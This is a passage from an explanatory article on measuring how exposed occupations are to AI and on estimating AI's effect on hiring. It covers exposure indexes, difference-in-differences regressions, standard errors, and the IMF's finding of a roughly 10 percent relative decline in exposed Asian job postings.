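The factor α ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. The minimum of 100 observations, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, protects privacy and keeps out noise. An occupation's score is again an average over its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how much time each one takes.

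This measure misses AI use in two cases. If a call center uses another company's AI, Anthropic has no record of that use. Because of the second condition, a task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 always scores zero, however many people now use Claude for it, so the measure isn't an independent check on the ratings.

Mouchel and colleagues tested the benchmark on 1,863 of the tasks that GPT-4 rated 0.5 or higher. They measured how often it rated a task with observed Claude use higher than a task without it. The result was equivalent to being right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The benchmark is better at ruling out tasks such as lifting boxes than at predicting which office tasks people will give to AI.

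Suppose people use Claude for the judge's reading and drafting, but always work alongside it. Then α is 0.5, and the judge scores 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23. Suppose also that people mostly hand the telemarketer's write-ups over to Claude, so α is 0.9, but the calls run on software that Anthropic can't see. The telemarketer then scores 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18.

| Measure | Judge | Telemarketer | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
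| Abilities (AIOE) | 6.3 | 6.0 | Judge |
| Abilities, adjusted for complementarity | 3.8 | 5.2 | Telemarketer |
| Task ratings, half credit for future software | 0.45 | 0.55 | Telemarketer |
| Task ratings, direct exposure only | 0.45 | 0.20 | Judge |
| Observed use of Claude | 0.23 | 0.18 | Judge |

The order of real occupations also changes between sets of ratings. In the 2023 benchmark, court reporters scored 0.96 and paralegals 0.53. When Mouchel and colleagues had newer AI models rate the same tasks, court reporters scored 0.21 and paralegals 0.86.

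### Where to draw the line

Economists can use the exposure scores themselves or divide occupations into groups. Three recent studies of American postings used groups. The New York Fed economists, in Liberty Street Economics, called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2, and got similar results with other cutoffs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* separates the top half of occupations from the rest. Liu and colleagues also split at the median, but they ranked occupations by how easily AI could substitute for workers and compared occupations with similar exposure. Their question differs from the one in the IMF's headline because it is closer to comparing telemarketers with lawyers than to comparing both with roofers.

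The choice of groups affects the size of the result. In this example of six invented occupations, postings for each fall by 12 percent times its exposure score.

| Exposure score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in postings (percent) | −1.2 | −3.6 | −5.4 | −6.6 | −8.4 | −10.8 |

If all six are equally large, an economist can get any of these from the same data:

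- a gap of 5.2 percentage points between the top half and the bottom half
- a gap of 5.4 points between the top third and everyone else
- a gap of 7.2 points between the top third and the bottom third, leaving out the middle
- a decline of 12 percent for a move from no exposure to full exposure, using the score itself

A "10 percent decline" in one study and a "5 percent decline" in another may therefore describe the same labor market.

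Using the exposure score itself keeps all the information, but the usual model is linear, so it assumes that a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 matters as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9. That assumption is wrong if employers cut back on hiring only where AI can do nearly the whole job, and comparing groups of occupations may then describe the data better. The linear model also treats the distances between scores as meaningful, which is hard to defend for an index like the AIOE that only ranks occupations.

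A cutoff makes the result sensitive to small changes in the ratings of occupations near it. In the example, the occupations at 0.45 and 0.55 are on opposite sides of the median, although their postings fell by almost the same amount. If a small change in the ratings made them switch sides, the gap between the halves would shrink from 5.2 to 4.4 points. The effect can be much larger when an occupation near the cutoff has a large share of all postings.

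A fixed cutoff is especially fragile because a general rise or fall in the scores can move many occupations across it. In one version of their index, Mouchel and colleagues gave the AI models extra material about each task, including news reports and facts about the workplace, and told them to identify the step that takes most of the time. As a result, 136 occupations with 19.8 million workers fell below 0.5, and none rose above it. A median cutoff avoids this problem because half the occupations are always on each side, but half then count as highly exposed whether AI is useful for nearly every job or for hardly any. The simplest safeguard is to try several cutoffs, as the New York Fed economists did, and then leave out the occupations near the cutoff.

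### American tasks in other countries

All these indexes assume that people with the same occupation code do roughly the same work everywhere. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that differences in equipment rarely change an occupation's essential activities, and that when they do, the worker usually gets a different code. For example, a worker in a factory with few machines counts as a manufacturing laborer instead of a machine operator.

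This argument is more convincing for factories than for offices. ISCO has one code for accountants, whether they analyze a company's finances or mostly copy figures from paper receipts. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, a working paper from the International Labour Organization, found that workers in developing countries do fewer non-routine analytical tasks even within highly exposed occupations. They argue that exposure measures therefore need adapting.

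For a comparison within each country, however, the scores only have to put occupations in roughly the right order. If every office job in Kenya is a third less exposed than its American equivalent, Kenyan accountants are still more exposed than Kenyan drivers, and a median cutoff produces the same groups. But errors in the order put some occupations in the wrong group and, if they are random, shrink the measured gap as coding errors do. Such errors are a third possible reason why the effect looks small in the poorer Asian economies, besides the slower spread of AI and the thinner coverage of postings that Lee mentions.

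The mix of exposed jobs also varies between rich and poor countries. According to IMF slides, 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies combine high exposure with low complementarity, and 27 percent combine high exposure with high complementarity. In low-income countries the shares are 18 and 8 percent. So about 55 percent of exposed jobs in advanced economies are the kind AI is more likely to replace, compared with almost 70 percent in low-income countries. Even if AI had the same effect on each kind of job in every country, exposed jobs would do worse on average in low-income countries. These shares are also based on American task descriptions, so they are uncertain for the same reason.

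Developing economies may not have enough AI use to base scores on local data, which would otherwise seem the natural solution. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, found that AI use in these economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals, and that AI spreads less easily where English isn't an official language. With a threshold like Anthropic's 100 observations per task, most occupations in such a country would probably score zero.

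### Scores that age

An exposure score reflects what AI could do when the score was created. Felten's team designed the AIOE for software that finds patterns and makes predictions. GPT-4 rated tasks for the 2023 benchmark before AI systems could reliably operate a browser or an office program. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026.

In their own ratings, Mouchel and colleagues assumed a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. In the version they also adjusted to match Claude use, 65 percent of occupations scored at least 0.05 lower than in the benchmark, and only 7 percent scored at least 0.05 higher. Progress in AI would not by itself explain lower scores. The score for court reporters fell, for example, even though AI had not become worse at transcribing speech. Mouchel and colleagues told the newer models to judge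 each task by its most time-consuming step and to treat work that requires someone's presence as unexposed. They acknowledge that the models, the instructions and the definition of AI all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from progress in AI.

The order of occupations changed much less than the scores. The rank correlation between the two indexes, which would be 1 if the order were identical, is about 0.91. A study that splits occupations at the median would therefore put most of them in the same group under either index. But when only direct exposure counts, the correlation falls to 0.54, and the old and new scores would group occupations quite differently.

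Old scores also have an advantage, because hiring after November 2022 can't affect an index built before then. It can affect scores based on current AI use. Companies that have trouble finding programmers may turn to Claude, for example, and programming would then show both high AI use and weak hiring, although AI didn't cause the weakness. The choice of measure can determine a study's result. Cerina and colleagues found an effect on postings mainly when they measured exposure by use instead of by capability. Updating the scores every year creates another problem, because occupations move between groups and the exposed group can shrink or grow without any change in recruiting.

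Another option is to score the postings themselves, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does, so that two advertisements for the same occupation can have different scores. In its data, senior postings are more exposed on average than junior ones in the same occupation, and an occupation's average score changes over time. A single score per occupation hides both patterns. Scoring postings would also be a natural way to handle differences between countries, since an advertisement for an accountant in Nairobi describes the job as it is done there.

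Employers write job postings for the work they still want people to do. If a law firm uses AI for its first drafts, it may stop mentioning drafting in its postings, which will then look less exposed because AI has taken over part of the job. An analyst can avoid this by scoring only postings from before ChatGPT and keeping those scores fixed for each occupation and country, but the scores won't reflect how the work has changed since.

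## Comparing hiring in more and less exposed occupations over time

After matching each posting to an occupation and giving each occupation an exposure score, economists can compare how recruiting changed in more and less exposed occupations. The IMF's equation is not publicly available, but Lee describes the Asian comparison in enough detail to infer the equation's likely form. Economists who study American postings use a very similar method.

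### Four numbers

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. The simplest version needs only four numbers, shown below for an invented country in a slump.

| Postings | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 1,000 | 720 | 0.72 |
| Less exposed occupations | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 |

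relative decline = 1 − 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 10 percent

Postings for exposed occupations fell by 28 percent, from 1,000 to 720, mostly because of the slump. The calculation assumes that without AI they would have fallen by 20 percent, to 800, as postings for less exposed occupations did. The actual figure of 720 is 10 percent lower than that.

In a second country, where hiring is booming, postings might fall from 1,000 to 990 for exposed occupations and rise from 1,000 to 1,100 for the others. The relative decline is again 10 percent, because 990 is 90 percent of 1,100. But total postings rose by 4.5 percent in this country, whereas they fell by 24 percent in the first.

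According to 林, a slide from Kirti's talk in Bangkok listed a fall of about 10 percent in employer demand without a comparison group. Someone who saw only the slide would think postings had fallen from, say, 1,000 to 900, which didn't happen in either of the invented countries.

### Openings that change groups

Employers may respond to AI by advertising different jobs instead of fewer. A bank might stop recruiting data-entry clerks and use the money to recruit advisers who meet customers in person. If 100 openings move in this way from the exposed group to the other, and both groups start at 1,000, the new counts are 900 and 1,100. The relative decline is

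1 − 0.90 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 18 percent

although employers want exactly as many people as before. Had they simply dropped the 100 openings, the counts would be 900 and 1,000 and the relative decline only 10 percent. The estimate is nearly twice as large when no openings disappear, because every opening that moves counts once as a loss and once as a gain. It takes only about 53 moves per 1,000 openings to produce a relative decline of 10 percent.

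Data on workers can't rule this out. Lee reports that the IMF saw no flow of workers toward less exposed occupations, and that only about 5 percent of workers change occupation in a year. But the bank can recruit its advisers straight from university, so openings can move between the groups without any worker changing occupation. A more informative check would be whether the same employers' total postings fell, or whether their less exposed postings rose above the earlier trend.

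AI can also change hiring in both groups at once. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, splits the effect of a firm's AI adoption into a productivity effect across the whole firm and changes in the tasks of particular types of workers. Suppose adoption helps a firm grow and raises its demand for all workers by 5 percent, while AI takes over enough tasks to cut demand for exposed workers by 10 percent. If the firm had 1,000 openings in each group, it would now have 945 for exposed workers and 1,050 for the less exposed. Comparing the groups gives a relative decline of 10 percent, because the growth they share cancels out, but exposed openings fell by only 5.5 percent.

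The comparison would also miss a drop in hiring that affected more and less exposed occupations equally. According to Lee, the IMF's projections for Asia assume that AI has no effect on less exposed occupations, an assumption the IMF calls conservative.

### From the table to a regression

Economists usually write the comparison as a regression, an equation that software fits to the data:

log(postings) = a + b × Exposed + c × After + d × Exposed × After

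"Exposed" is 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the other. "After" is 1 for months after ChatGPT's release and 0 for earlier ones. In the slump example, a is the logarithm of 1,000, the number of postings the less exposed group started with, and b is zero because both groups started at the same level. The change in the less exposed group is c, which is log 0.80, or −0.223. The additional change in the exposed group is d, which is −0.105. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power −0.105 gives 0.90, a relative decline of 10 percent.

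Using logarithms lets the regression compare proportional changes in occupations of different sizes. An occupation that falls from 20,000 postings to 18,000 and one that falls from 200 to 180 both change by −0.105. In a regression on raw counts, the larger occupation would have far more influence on the result. The coefficient is close to the percentage change when the change is small, but the two differ more as the change grows. Liu and colleagues found a relative decline of 40 percent in administrative support, which corresponds to a coefficient of about −0.51.

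Using logarithms also affects whether two groups count as moving together. If one group has 1,000 postings, the other has 500 and both shrink by a tenth, they lose 100 and 50. These declines are equal in logarithms but differ by 50 in raw counts. Economists therefore have to decide whether a slump would have reduced both groups' postings by the same percentage or by the same number. The same percentage is usually more plausible for recruiting.

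Real data have hundreds of occupations instead of two groups, and many countries and months. A regression that fits Lee's description of the Asian chapter would be

log(postings) = β × Exposure × After + occupation-in-country effect + country-industry-month effect + error

Each row of the data now covers one occupation, country, industry and month. The coefficient β measures what d measured before. "Exposure" and "After" no longer appear on their own because the two fixed effects already account for them. Lee adds that IMF staff controlled for how well an occupation suits remote work, and the usual way is to include a remote work × After term.

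"Exposure" can be 0 or 1, as in the table, or the occupation's own score. With a score, β is the estimated effect of moving from zero to full exposure, which may be a larger difference than any in the data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) applies a regression of this kind to American unemployment insurance records. These records identify only 22 broad occupation groups, whose average scores range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work. The paper plots effects for a move from 0 to 1, so the implied difference between these two groups, in logarithms, is only about two-thirds as large.

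### What the fixed effects remove

A fixed effect gives each group in the data its own baseline. For the occupation-in-country effect, each group is one occupation in one country, so lasting differences in level between these groups don't affect β. For example, β is unaffected if Thai employers always advertise far more jobs for sales staff than for actuaries, or always advertise a larger share of the sales jobs online.

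The country-industry-month effect removes anything that changes all of an industry's postings in one country and month by the same percentage. This matters because exposed occupations cluster in certain industries, so an industry-wide change could otherwise look like an effect of AI. For example, banks in one country might cut recruiting for every occupation by 30 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, while hotels change nothing.

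| Postings | Exposed, before | Exposed, after | Less exposed, before | Less exposed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 800 | 560 | 200 | 140 |
| Hotels | 200 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 1,000 | 940 |

Both groups fell by 30 percent within banks and neither changed within hotels, so a comparison within each industry correctly shows no effect. The totals, however, show a relative decline of 19 percent (1 − 0.76 ÷ 0.94).

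The same fixed effect can also remove part of AI's impact on hiring. If customers start using AI to translate their own documents, translation agencies may stop recruiting translators, project managers and receptionists alike. The country-industry-month effect then absorbs the entire decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues face a similar trade-off because their estimate for young workers controls for firm-level shocks. If a firm cuts all its staff equally after losing its biggest client, this control keeps the cuts from distorting the result, but it also excludes equal cuts caused by AI.

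Fine comparisons also use less of the data. If an industry in a small country advertises only exposed jobs in a given month, there is nothing to compare them with, so those postings don't help to estimate β. The estimate from a regression on 40 million postings may therefore depend mostly on the larger countries and on industries that recruit both kinds of workers.

Neither fixed effect removes a shock that affects some occupations in an industry more than others. If banks stop recruiting programmers but keep recruiting security guards, β includes the difference, whatever its cause.

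In their own regression on postings, the New York Fed economists weighted each occupation by its number of vacancies in 2019. When weights come from before the event, an occupation doesn't lose influence as it shrinks. Suppose two exposed occupations start with 100 postings each, and one falls to 50 while the other stays at 100. With equal weights, the average change in logarithms corresponds to a decline of 29 percent. With weights based on the later counts, the shrinking occupation gets only a third of the weight, and the decline is 21 percent. Neither figure matches the 25 percent fall in the group's total postings, because the average of logarithms differs from the logarithm of a total.

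### One estimate per quarter

A single β averages everything after November 2022 into one number. An event study instead estimates the gap separately for every period:

log(postings) = Σ (β_q × Exposure × Quarter_q) + fixed effects + error

"Quarter_q" is 1 in quarter q and 0 otherwise, so each quarter has its own β. The economist leaves out one quarter and measures the others against it. For the chart in Liberty Street Economics, that was the third quarter of 2022. The New York Fed used simpler fixed effects than those Lee describes for Asia, with one for each occupation and one for economy-wide changes in each quarter. A slump confined to one industry could still affect its estimates.

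In the World Bank study, Liu and colleagues estimated that postings for American occupations more vulnerable to substitution fell by an average of 12 percent relative to less vulnerable ones. That average doesn't show how the estimated gap changed over time. It grew from 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release to 18 percent by the third.

An event study also relies less on the assumption that AI arrived all at once. The simpler regression counts everything from November 2022 onward as "After". Frank and colleagues argue that no single release date separates "before AI" from "after AI". AI models were improving before ChatGPT and kept improving afterwards, and employers can change their plans because of what they expect AI to do. An event study estimates the effect separately for each quarter, so it can show an effect that starts late and builds gradually.

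The other option is to study a later and more specific event. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* uses the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's programming agent, and compares firms instead of occupations. In one test, it averages occupational exposure scores over each firm's postings from July to September 2025 and checks whether the averages predict later changes in recruiting. When the regression also included a measure of the firm's exposure to AI agents, none of the occupational measures was significant at the 5 percent level, while exposure to agents remained significant after six and nine months. Occupational scores may therefore be poor predictors of which firms change their recruiting when a particular tool comes out. They could still be useful for comparing occupations, which this test did not examine.

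### Checking the years before ChatGPT

Difference-in-differences depends on parallel trends, the assumption that hiring in more and less exposed occupations would have followed the same trend if ChatGPT hadn't been released. Economists can't observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so they check whether the two groups followed the same trend before its release.

If AI had a significant effect, the New York Fed economists would expect the estimates to be statistically indistinguishable from zero in every quarter before the reference quarter, and a lasting gap to open at some point after the release. The two invented countries below show why the earlier estimates matter. Each number is the percentage gap between exposed and less exposed postings, relative to the last year before the release.

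| Years from release | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | +1 | 0 | −3 | −8 | −10 |
| Country B | +10 | +5 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 |

Country A passes the check. In country B, exposed occupations lose 5 points every year, both before and after ChatGPT's release. But comparing only the average gap before and after the release gives a decline of about 7 points in country A and 15 points in country B, so the estimate is larger in the country with no sign of an AI effect.

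American postings fail the check in a similar way. In the New York Fed's data, the gap began to open before 2022 and showed no clear further break after the release. It stabilized after 2023, which the economists find hard to reconcile with AI gradually displacing workers.

Frank and colleagues found the same kind of failure without using postings. They measured unemployment risk, roughly the probability that a worker in a given occupation claims unemployment benefits. This risk is typically 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations. The difference grew during 2020 and 2021, then narrowed sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. When they set the dividing date at November 2022, they got a large and highly significant effect of exposure, but it was no longer significant once they controlled for interest rates. They also used software to search the monthly data for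 the dates when the trend changed. This is a useful safeguard because an analyst who picks a date in advance will get an estimate for that date whether or not anything happened then.

A failed check applies only to the groups compared. Liu and colleagues compared two groups with similar exposure, so those groups could have moved together before the release even though the New York Fed's did not. The U.S. result also doesn't carry over to Asia, where Lee reports that the groups moved almost together.

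A passed check is more reassuring when the early estimates are precise. Suppose exposed postings had been falling by 3 percent a year before ChatGPT, but the margin of error on each early estimate was 8 points either way. Two years of drift would be indistinguishable from zero, and the check would pass. If the drift continued for three more years, it would produce a gap of about 9 percent, nearly the size of the IMF's Asian estimate. Careful researchers therefore calculate the steepest earlier drift that the data can't rule out, extend it past ChatGPT's release, and check whether any effect remains. Lee gives no margins of error for the years before ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much drift could have gone undetected in the Asian data.

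### Cells without postings

Dividing postings by occupation, country, industry and month produces a very large number of cells. With the 436 occupations of ISCO-08, 20 industries and 100 months, the 19 Asian economies alone would have 16.6 million cells for 40 million postings, an average of 2.4 per cell. All 110 economies would have about 96 million cells, with an average of 7.3 postings each. Many cells would be empty, because postings concentrate in large countries and common occupations. These figures are illustrative, since no source describes how finely the IMF divided its data.

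Empty cells are a problem because zero has no logarithm. The easiest solution is to drop them, but this can hide the decline the economist is looking for. Suppose ten small towns each have one posting for a translator before ChatGPT, and afterwards five still have one and five have none. Postings have halved, but the count in each remaining cell is the same as before, so the regression shows no change.

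Many researchers add 1 to every count before taking the logarithm. This keeps the empty cells, but the estimate then depends on how many postings each cell contains. For the ten towns, the estimated decline is 29 percent. If one city went from 1,000 postings to 500, the same method would give a decline of almost exactly 50 percent.

Poisson regression usually handles the problem better. It models the expected number of postings instead of the logarithm of the actual number:

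expected postings = exp(β × Exposure × After + fixed effects)

The expected number is always above zero, but the actual number can be zero, so the economist can keep the empty cells. Keeping them gives the correct decline of 50 percent for the ten towns. An occupation that never has a posting in a country still adds nothing, since there is no change to measure. Combining three months into a quarter also helps by leaving fewer empty cells, though it makes the timing less precise. Frank and colleagues show quarterly averages in their charts but use the monthly data for their formal analysis of timing.

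An empty cell can also mean missing data instead of no recruiting, as when a job board drops out of the postings data. Unemployment records have the same problem. Most pairs of a state and an occupation group with no reported claimants are in California, Connecticut, Delaware and Nebraska. An entire occupation group in California is unlikely to have had nobody claiming benefits, so at least some of these gaps presumably come from incomplete reporting. Frank and colleagues left out pairs without data, then repeated the analysis without the four states and got the same overall result.

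### Why the sample is much smaller than 700 million

With 700 million postings, random noise in the counts adds very little error to the estimate. If the postings were spread evenly over the four cells of the first table, the standard error of the relative decline (its typical random error) would be about 0.015 percentage points. Economists usually report a 95 percent confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for a decline of 10 percent would be 9.97 to 10.03 percent.

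This precision is misleading. Suppose the data contained only two occupations, translators and roofers, with 350 million postings each. An economist would know almost exactly how much translators' postings had fallen relative to roofers', but the difference could come from AI, a construction boom or anything else that affected one of the two occupations. Adding other occupations would help separate these explanations in a way that adding more postings for translators and roofers wouldn't.

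Exposure scores vary only between occupations, so the useful sample size is closer to the number of occupations, at most a few hundred. Each has its own ups and downs that have nothing to do with AI. If these typically move an occupation's postings by 30 log points (a change of 0.30 in the logarithm), and there are 200 occupations in each group, the standard error is

0.30 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.03

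This standard error is 200 times the one based on the number of postings. An estimated decline of 10 percent now has a confidence interval of about 5 to 15 percent. With only 22 occupation groups, as in the unemployment records, and equally large fluctuations, the standard error would be 0.13, and a 10 percent decline would be indistinguishable from zero.

Adding countries makes the estimate more precise only if an occupation's hiring rises and falls differently in different countries. A hiring slump for programmers in Thailand may be part of the same worldwide slump as the one in Japan. Suppose the 30 log points in the example combine 20 from worldwide shocks with about 22 from independent local ones. (They add as squares, so 20² + 22² ≈ 30².) Even with 110 equally large countries, the standard error falls only from 0.03 to 0.02, because averaging across countries does not reduce the worldwide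 part. Extra months also add little information, because an occupation with weak recruiting in March will probably have weak recruiting in April.

Economists deal with this by clustering standard errors, which allows the errors of observations in the same cluster to be related. If each occupation is one cluster across all countries and months, the calculation allows for worldwide shocks to translators. If each occupation in each country is a separate cluster, the calculation treats translators in Thailand and translators in Japan as independent. The second choice produces many more clusters and usually a narrower confidence interval, which is too narrow if countries share the shocks.

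Clustered standard errors are unreliable with as few as 22 clusters. A common alternative is to shuffle the exposure scores randomly among the occupations, estimate the gap again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the shuffled scores often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence of an AI effect. The test works best if the scores of related occupations move together in each shuffle, because hiring in related jobs, such as programmers and systems analysts, tends to rise and fall at the same time.

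Neither Lee nor 林 gives a standard error for the fall of about 10 percent in Asia or says how IMF staff clustered the errors. Clustering by occupation rather than by occupation within each country could change whether the confidence interval includes zero.

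## What the IMF found in the postings

The IMF's study of 700 million postings found that hiring fell in occupations highly exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. That is the only result on record, with no figures for the size or uncertainty of the relative decline and no separate results for rich and poor countries, for regions, or for junior and senior jobs.

A global estimate seems more likely to be in a separate working paper or staff note than in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the fund's main survey of the world economy, which also came out in October. The three chapters of the *Outlook* are about global prospects, cost-of-living crises and the international effects of corporate taxes, so the estimate could at most be in a passage or box within one of them.

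The Asian estimate of nearly 10 percent is a poor substitute for a global one. Even if the global pool contained all 40 million Asian postings and each posting counted equally, they would make up less than 6 percent of the total. With a 10 percent decline in those 19 economies, the global decline would be about 0.6 percent if nothing had changed in the other 91 economies, and about 19 percent if the decline there had been 20 percent.

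### The decline in Asia

The Asian estimate comes from "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era", the second chapter of the IMF's regional outlook. Divya Kirti presented the results in Bangkok on October 12, 2026, three days before the chapter came out. According to 林, he dated the decline to 2024 and 2025 and gave programming as an example of work in which AI helps a great deal. He gave jobs that depend on personal relationships with business partners or suppliers as examples of work in which it helps little.

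Programming may account for much of the decline. If a fifth of all exposed postings were for programmers and those fell by 30 percent, a fall of only 5 percent in the other exposed occupations would bring the average to 10 percent. Accountants and translators would then face a much milder decline than the headline 10 percent. IMF staff could check this by re-estimating the decline without programmers.

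The decline began more than a year after ChatGPT's release. That delay is plausible if AI was the cause, because employers had to try out the technology before changing their recruiting plans, but other causes could also have arisen in that time.

According to Lee, the gap between the two groups had leveled off by April 2026, when the data end. The decline took place in 2024 and 2025, so the gap can hardly have been flat for much more than a year.

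A steady gap means that postings for more and less exposed occupations are again changing by the same percentage, but the exposed occupations haven't recovered. If they would otherwise have had 100,000 openings a year, a steady 10 percent gap means 10,000 fewer openings each year. To close the gap, their postings would have to grow about 11 percent more than the others, because that is the increase needed to get from 90 back to 100.

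The leveling off may also be specific to Asia, or to the months before April. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes a different report, published in November, that found a growing decline in vacancies in the occupations most at risk from AI, including jobs that require several years' experience.

### From an hour to a day

For its main argument about the halt, the IMF compared the halt's timing with AI's progress, using a measure from METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. METR gives the models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

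Lee reports that the decline in Asian postings appeared when the time horizon was about an hour and didn't deepen as the horizon grew to about a day. IMF staff concluded that AI is changing work more than removing it.

Exposed postings fell by 10 percent as the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes in early 2023 to about an hour, and the decline stayed near 10 percent as the horizon grew to an eight-hour working day. The first increase was roughly four doublings, which works out to 2.5 percentage points per doubling. If each of the next three doublings had eliminated the same share of openings, the decline would have reached 17.5 percent.

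This is good evidence against the idea that hiring falls as soon as the best AI models improve. It is much weaker evidence about how AI that can do day-long tasks will eventually affect hiring, because employers had almost no time to respond. By METR's estimates, the best models could do hour-long tasks around early 2025 and tasks that take a full working day only around the beginning of 2026. The IMF's postings end in April 2026, so they cover only a few months after that. Even a firm that bought such a system immediately would have to test it, reorganize the work and wait for someone to leave before it advertised fewer jobs. If the delay is as long as the one between ChatGPT's release and the start of the decline, the effect wouldn't appear in postings until 2027.

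The time horizon also overstates what an employer can rely on. Few managers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time, and METR's time horizons for an 80 percent success rate are several times shorter. METR's tasks are mostly programming tasks with a clear goal, while the Asian data also cover accountants, clerks and translators. Their employers may use cheaper or older models than those at the top of METR's list.

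The comparison also has too few observations. AI's time horizon rose throughout the period, while the gap in postings first widened and then leveled off. That gives in effect two observations, one from each phase, and many other things changed between them.

### Why a decline might stop

The IMF attributes the halt to new demand from employers, who still recruit for exposed occupations but increasingly want people who can use AI. Liu quotes Kirti as saying that "employers do still want people in these jobs". In this account, AI takes over some tasks and the remaining workers become more productive, so employers benefit from continuing to hire them.

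Slow adoption could produce the same flat line. Suppose firms with a fifth of all exposed postings adopt AI and halve their recruiting for exposed jobs, so total exposed postings fall by 10 percent. If no other firms adopt AI in the following year, the decline stays at 10 percent, however much the models improve. When firms with another fifth of the postings adopt AI and also halve their recruiting for exposed jobs, the decline grows to 20 percent.

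This explanation only requires adoption to have grown too slowly to show up in noisy data. Adoption need not have paused, which seems unlikely at a time when AI use was spreading quickly. For example, if the adopters' share of exposed postings rose from 20 to 24 percent over a year, the decline would deepen from 10 to 12 percent. With a margin of error of 3 points, that change would be too small to detect. Slow adoption is especially plausible in the poorer economies, given Fan and Nguyen's finding that only a small group of professionals there uses AI much.

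The total could also stay level while the kinds of jobs advertised change. For example, exposed postings might fall from 1,000 to 900, with 20 of the 900 for people who build AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves). A year later, there might still be 900 postings, but with 60 for agent builders. All other exposed postings would have fallen from 880 to 840, or by another 4.5 percent. This would fit the IMF's claim that AI is changing work, but exposed workers who can't build agents, such as some translators, would have fewer jobs to apply for.

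Finally, AI may also have started to reduce recruiting in the less exposed occupations, which a comparison between the groups can't detect. This becomes more likely as AI improves. The absolute number of postings in each group would help, since a stable gap is more reassuring if both groups are growing than if both are shrinking.

New demand is a reasonable explanation for the halt, but the flat line alone doesn't favor it over slow adoption. IMF staff are more cautious than the phrase about changing work suggests. According to Lee, they write that the decline in hiring for exposed occupations has so far outweighed the new opportunities. They also expect the decline's effects to build slowly, because postings cover only new recruits.

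The chapter describes three possible futures, and the halt is compatible with all of them:

- AI spreads slowly because of practical constraints.
- Its effect on jobs becomes visible all at once in the next recession.
- AI is more disruptive than in either of these cases, which raises questions about taxing the profits from AI and about workers' rights to their own know-how.

Lee considers the recession scenario the most realistic because firms test AI in good times but wait for a downturn to decide on staff numbers. If that is right, the data up to April 2026 would show little of AI's eventual effect, because the region's economy was still growing strongly.

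### The firms that ask for AI skills

The IMF bases its case for new demand largely on the skills employers request in job postings. About 6 percent of firms in the Asian data ask for AI skills. IMF staff treat this as a lower bound, presumably because many firms use AI without mentioning it when they recruit. The skills include writing prompts, building agents, and *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which an AI system searches a company's documents and bases its answers on them. These requirements are more common in exposed occupations, and 林 reports that they have also grown more there since ChatGPT's release.

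The 6 percent is a share of firms, so it isn't comparable with shares of postings. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила працевлаштування* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that 10 percent of American vacancies require AI skills. That is probably a garbled version of the IMF's estimate that one in ten vacancies in advanced economies requires a new skill of any kind.

Openings that ask for AI skills can increase while a much larger number of other openings disappear. The careers desk of the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported in a headline that hiring is falling in jobs affected by AI, while people who know AI have more opportunities. For example, if the share of exposed postings that ask for AI skills doubles from 2 to 4 percent while the total falls from 1,000 to 900, postings that ask for AI skills rise from 20 to 36 and the rest fall from 980 to 864. Learning to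 use AI may be good advice for one applicant, but 16 additional openings are too few for everyone who would have applied for the 116 that disappeared.

Lee reports that recruiting grew faster at firms that ask for AI skills than at other firms, even in occupations exposed to AI. Krishna Srinivasan, head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, takes this kind of evidence to mean that employers still want knowledge workers, as long as those workers can do more with AI.

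Firms that adopt AI may appear to hire more because a firm that advertises more jobs is also more likely to mention AI in at least one of them. If every posting has a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 postings has a 9.6 percent chance of being classified as one that asks for AI skills. The chance rises to 18.2 percent with 20 postings and 63 percent with 100. Firms that expand their recruiting would therefore be overrepresented in the AI group even if AI had no effect on them. IMF staff could have avoided this by classifying firms by their earlier postings, but their procedure isn't on record.

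Growth can also lead a company to adopt AI. A company with rising sales has money for new software and specialists to run it, while a struggling one freezes recruiting and its technology budget. Good management could also explain why growth and AI adoption occur together, since well-run firms tend to grow faster and try new tools earlier.

In Asia, demand for AI hardware is another reason for caution. Georgieva describes the AI boom as a boost to demand, particularly in the United States and the Asian countries that supply its hardware. InternetUA reports her estimate that the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies. A chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea may ask for AI skills and recruit heavily because global demand for its chips is high. It would then count as evidence that AI benefits employment even if its own staff never used AI at work. Comparing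 firms within the same industry would remove only part of this effect, because chipmakers and their suppliers don't all benefit equally.

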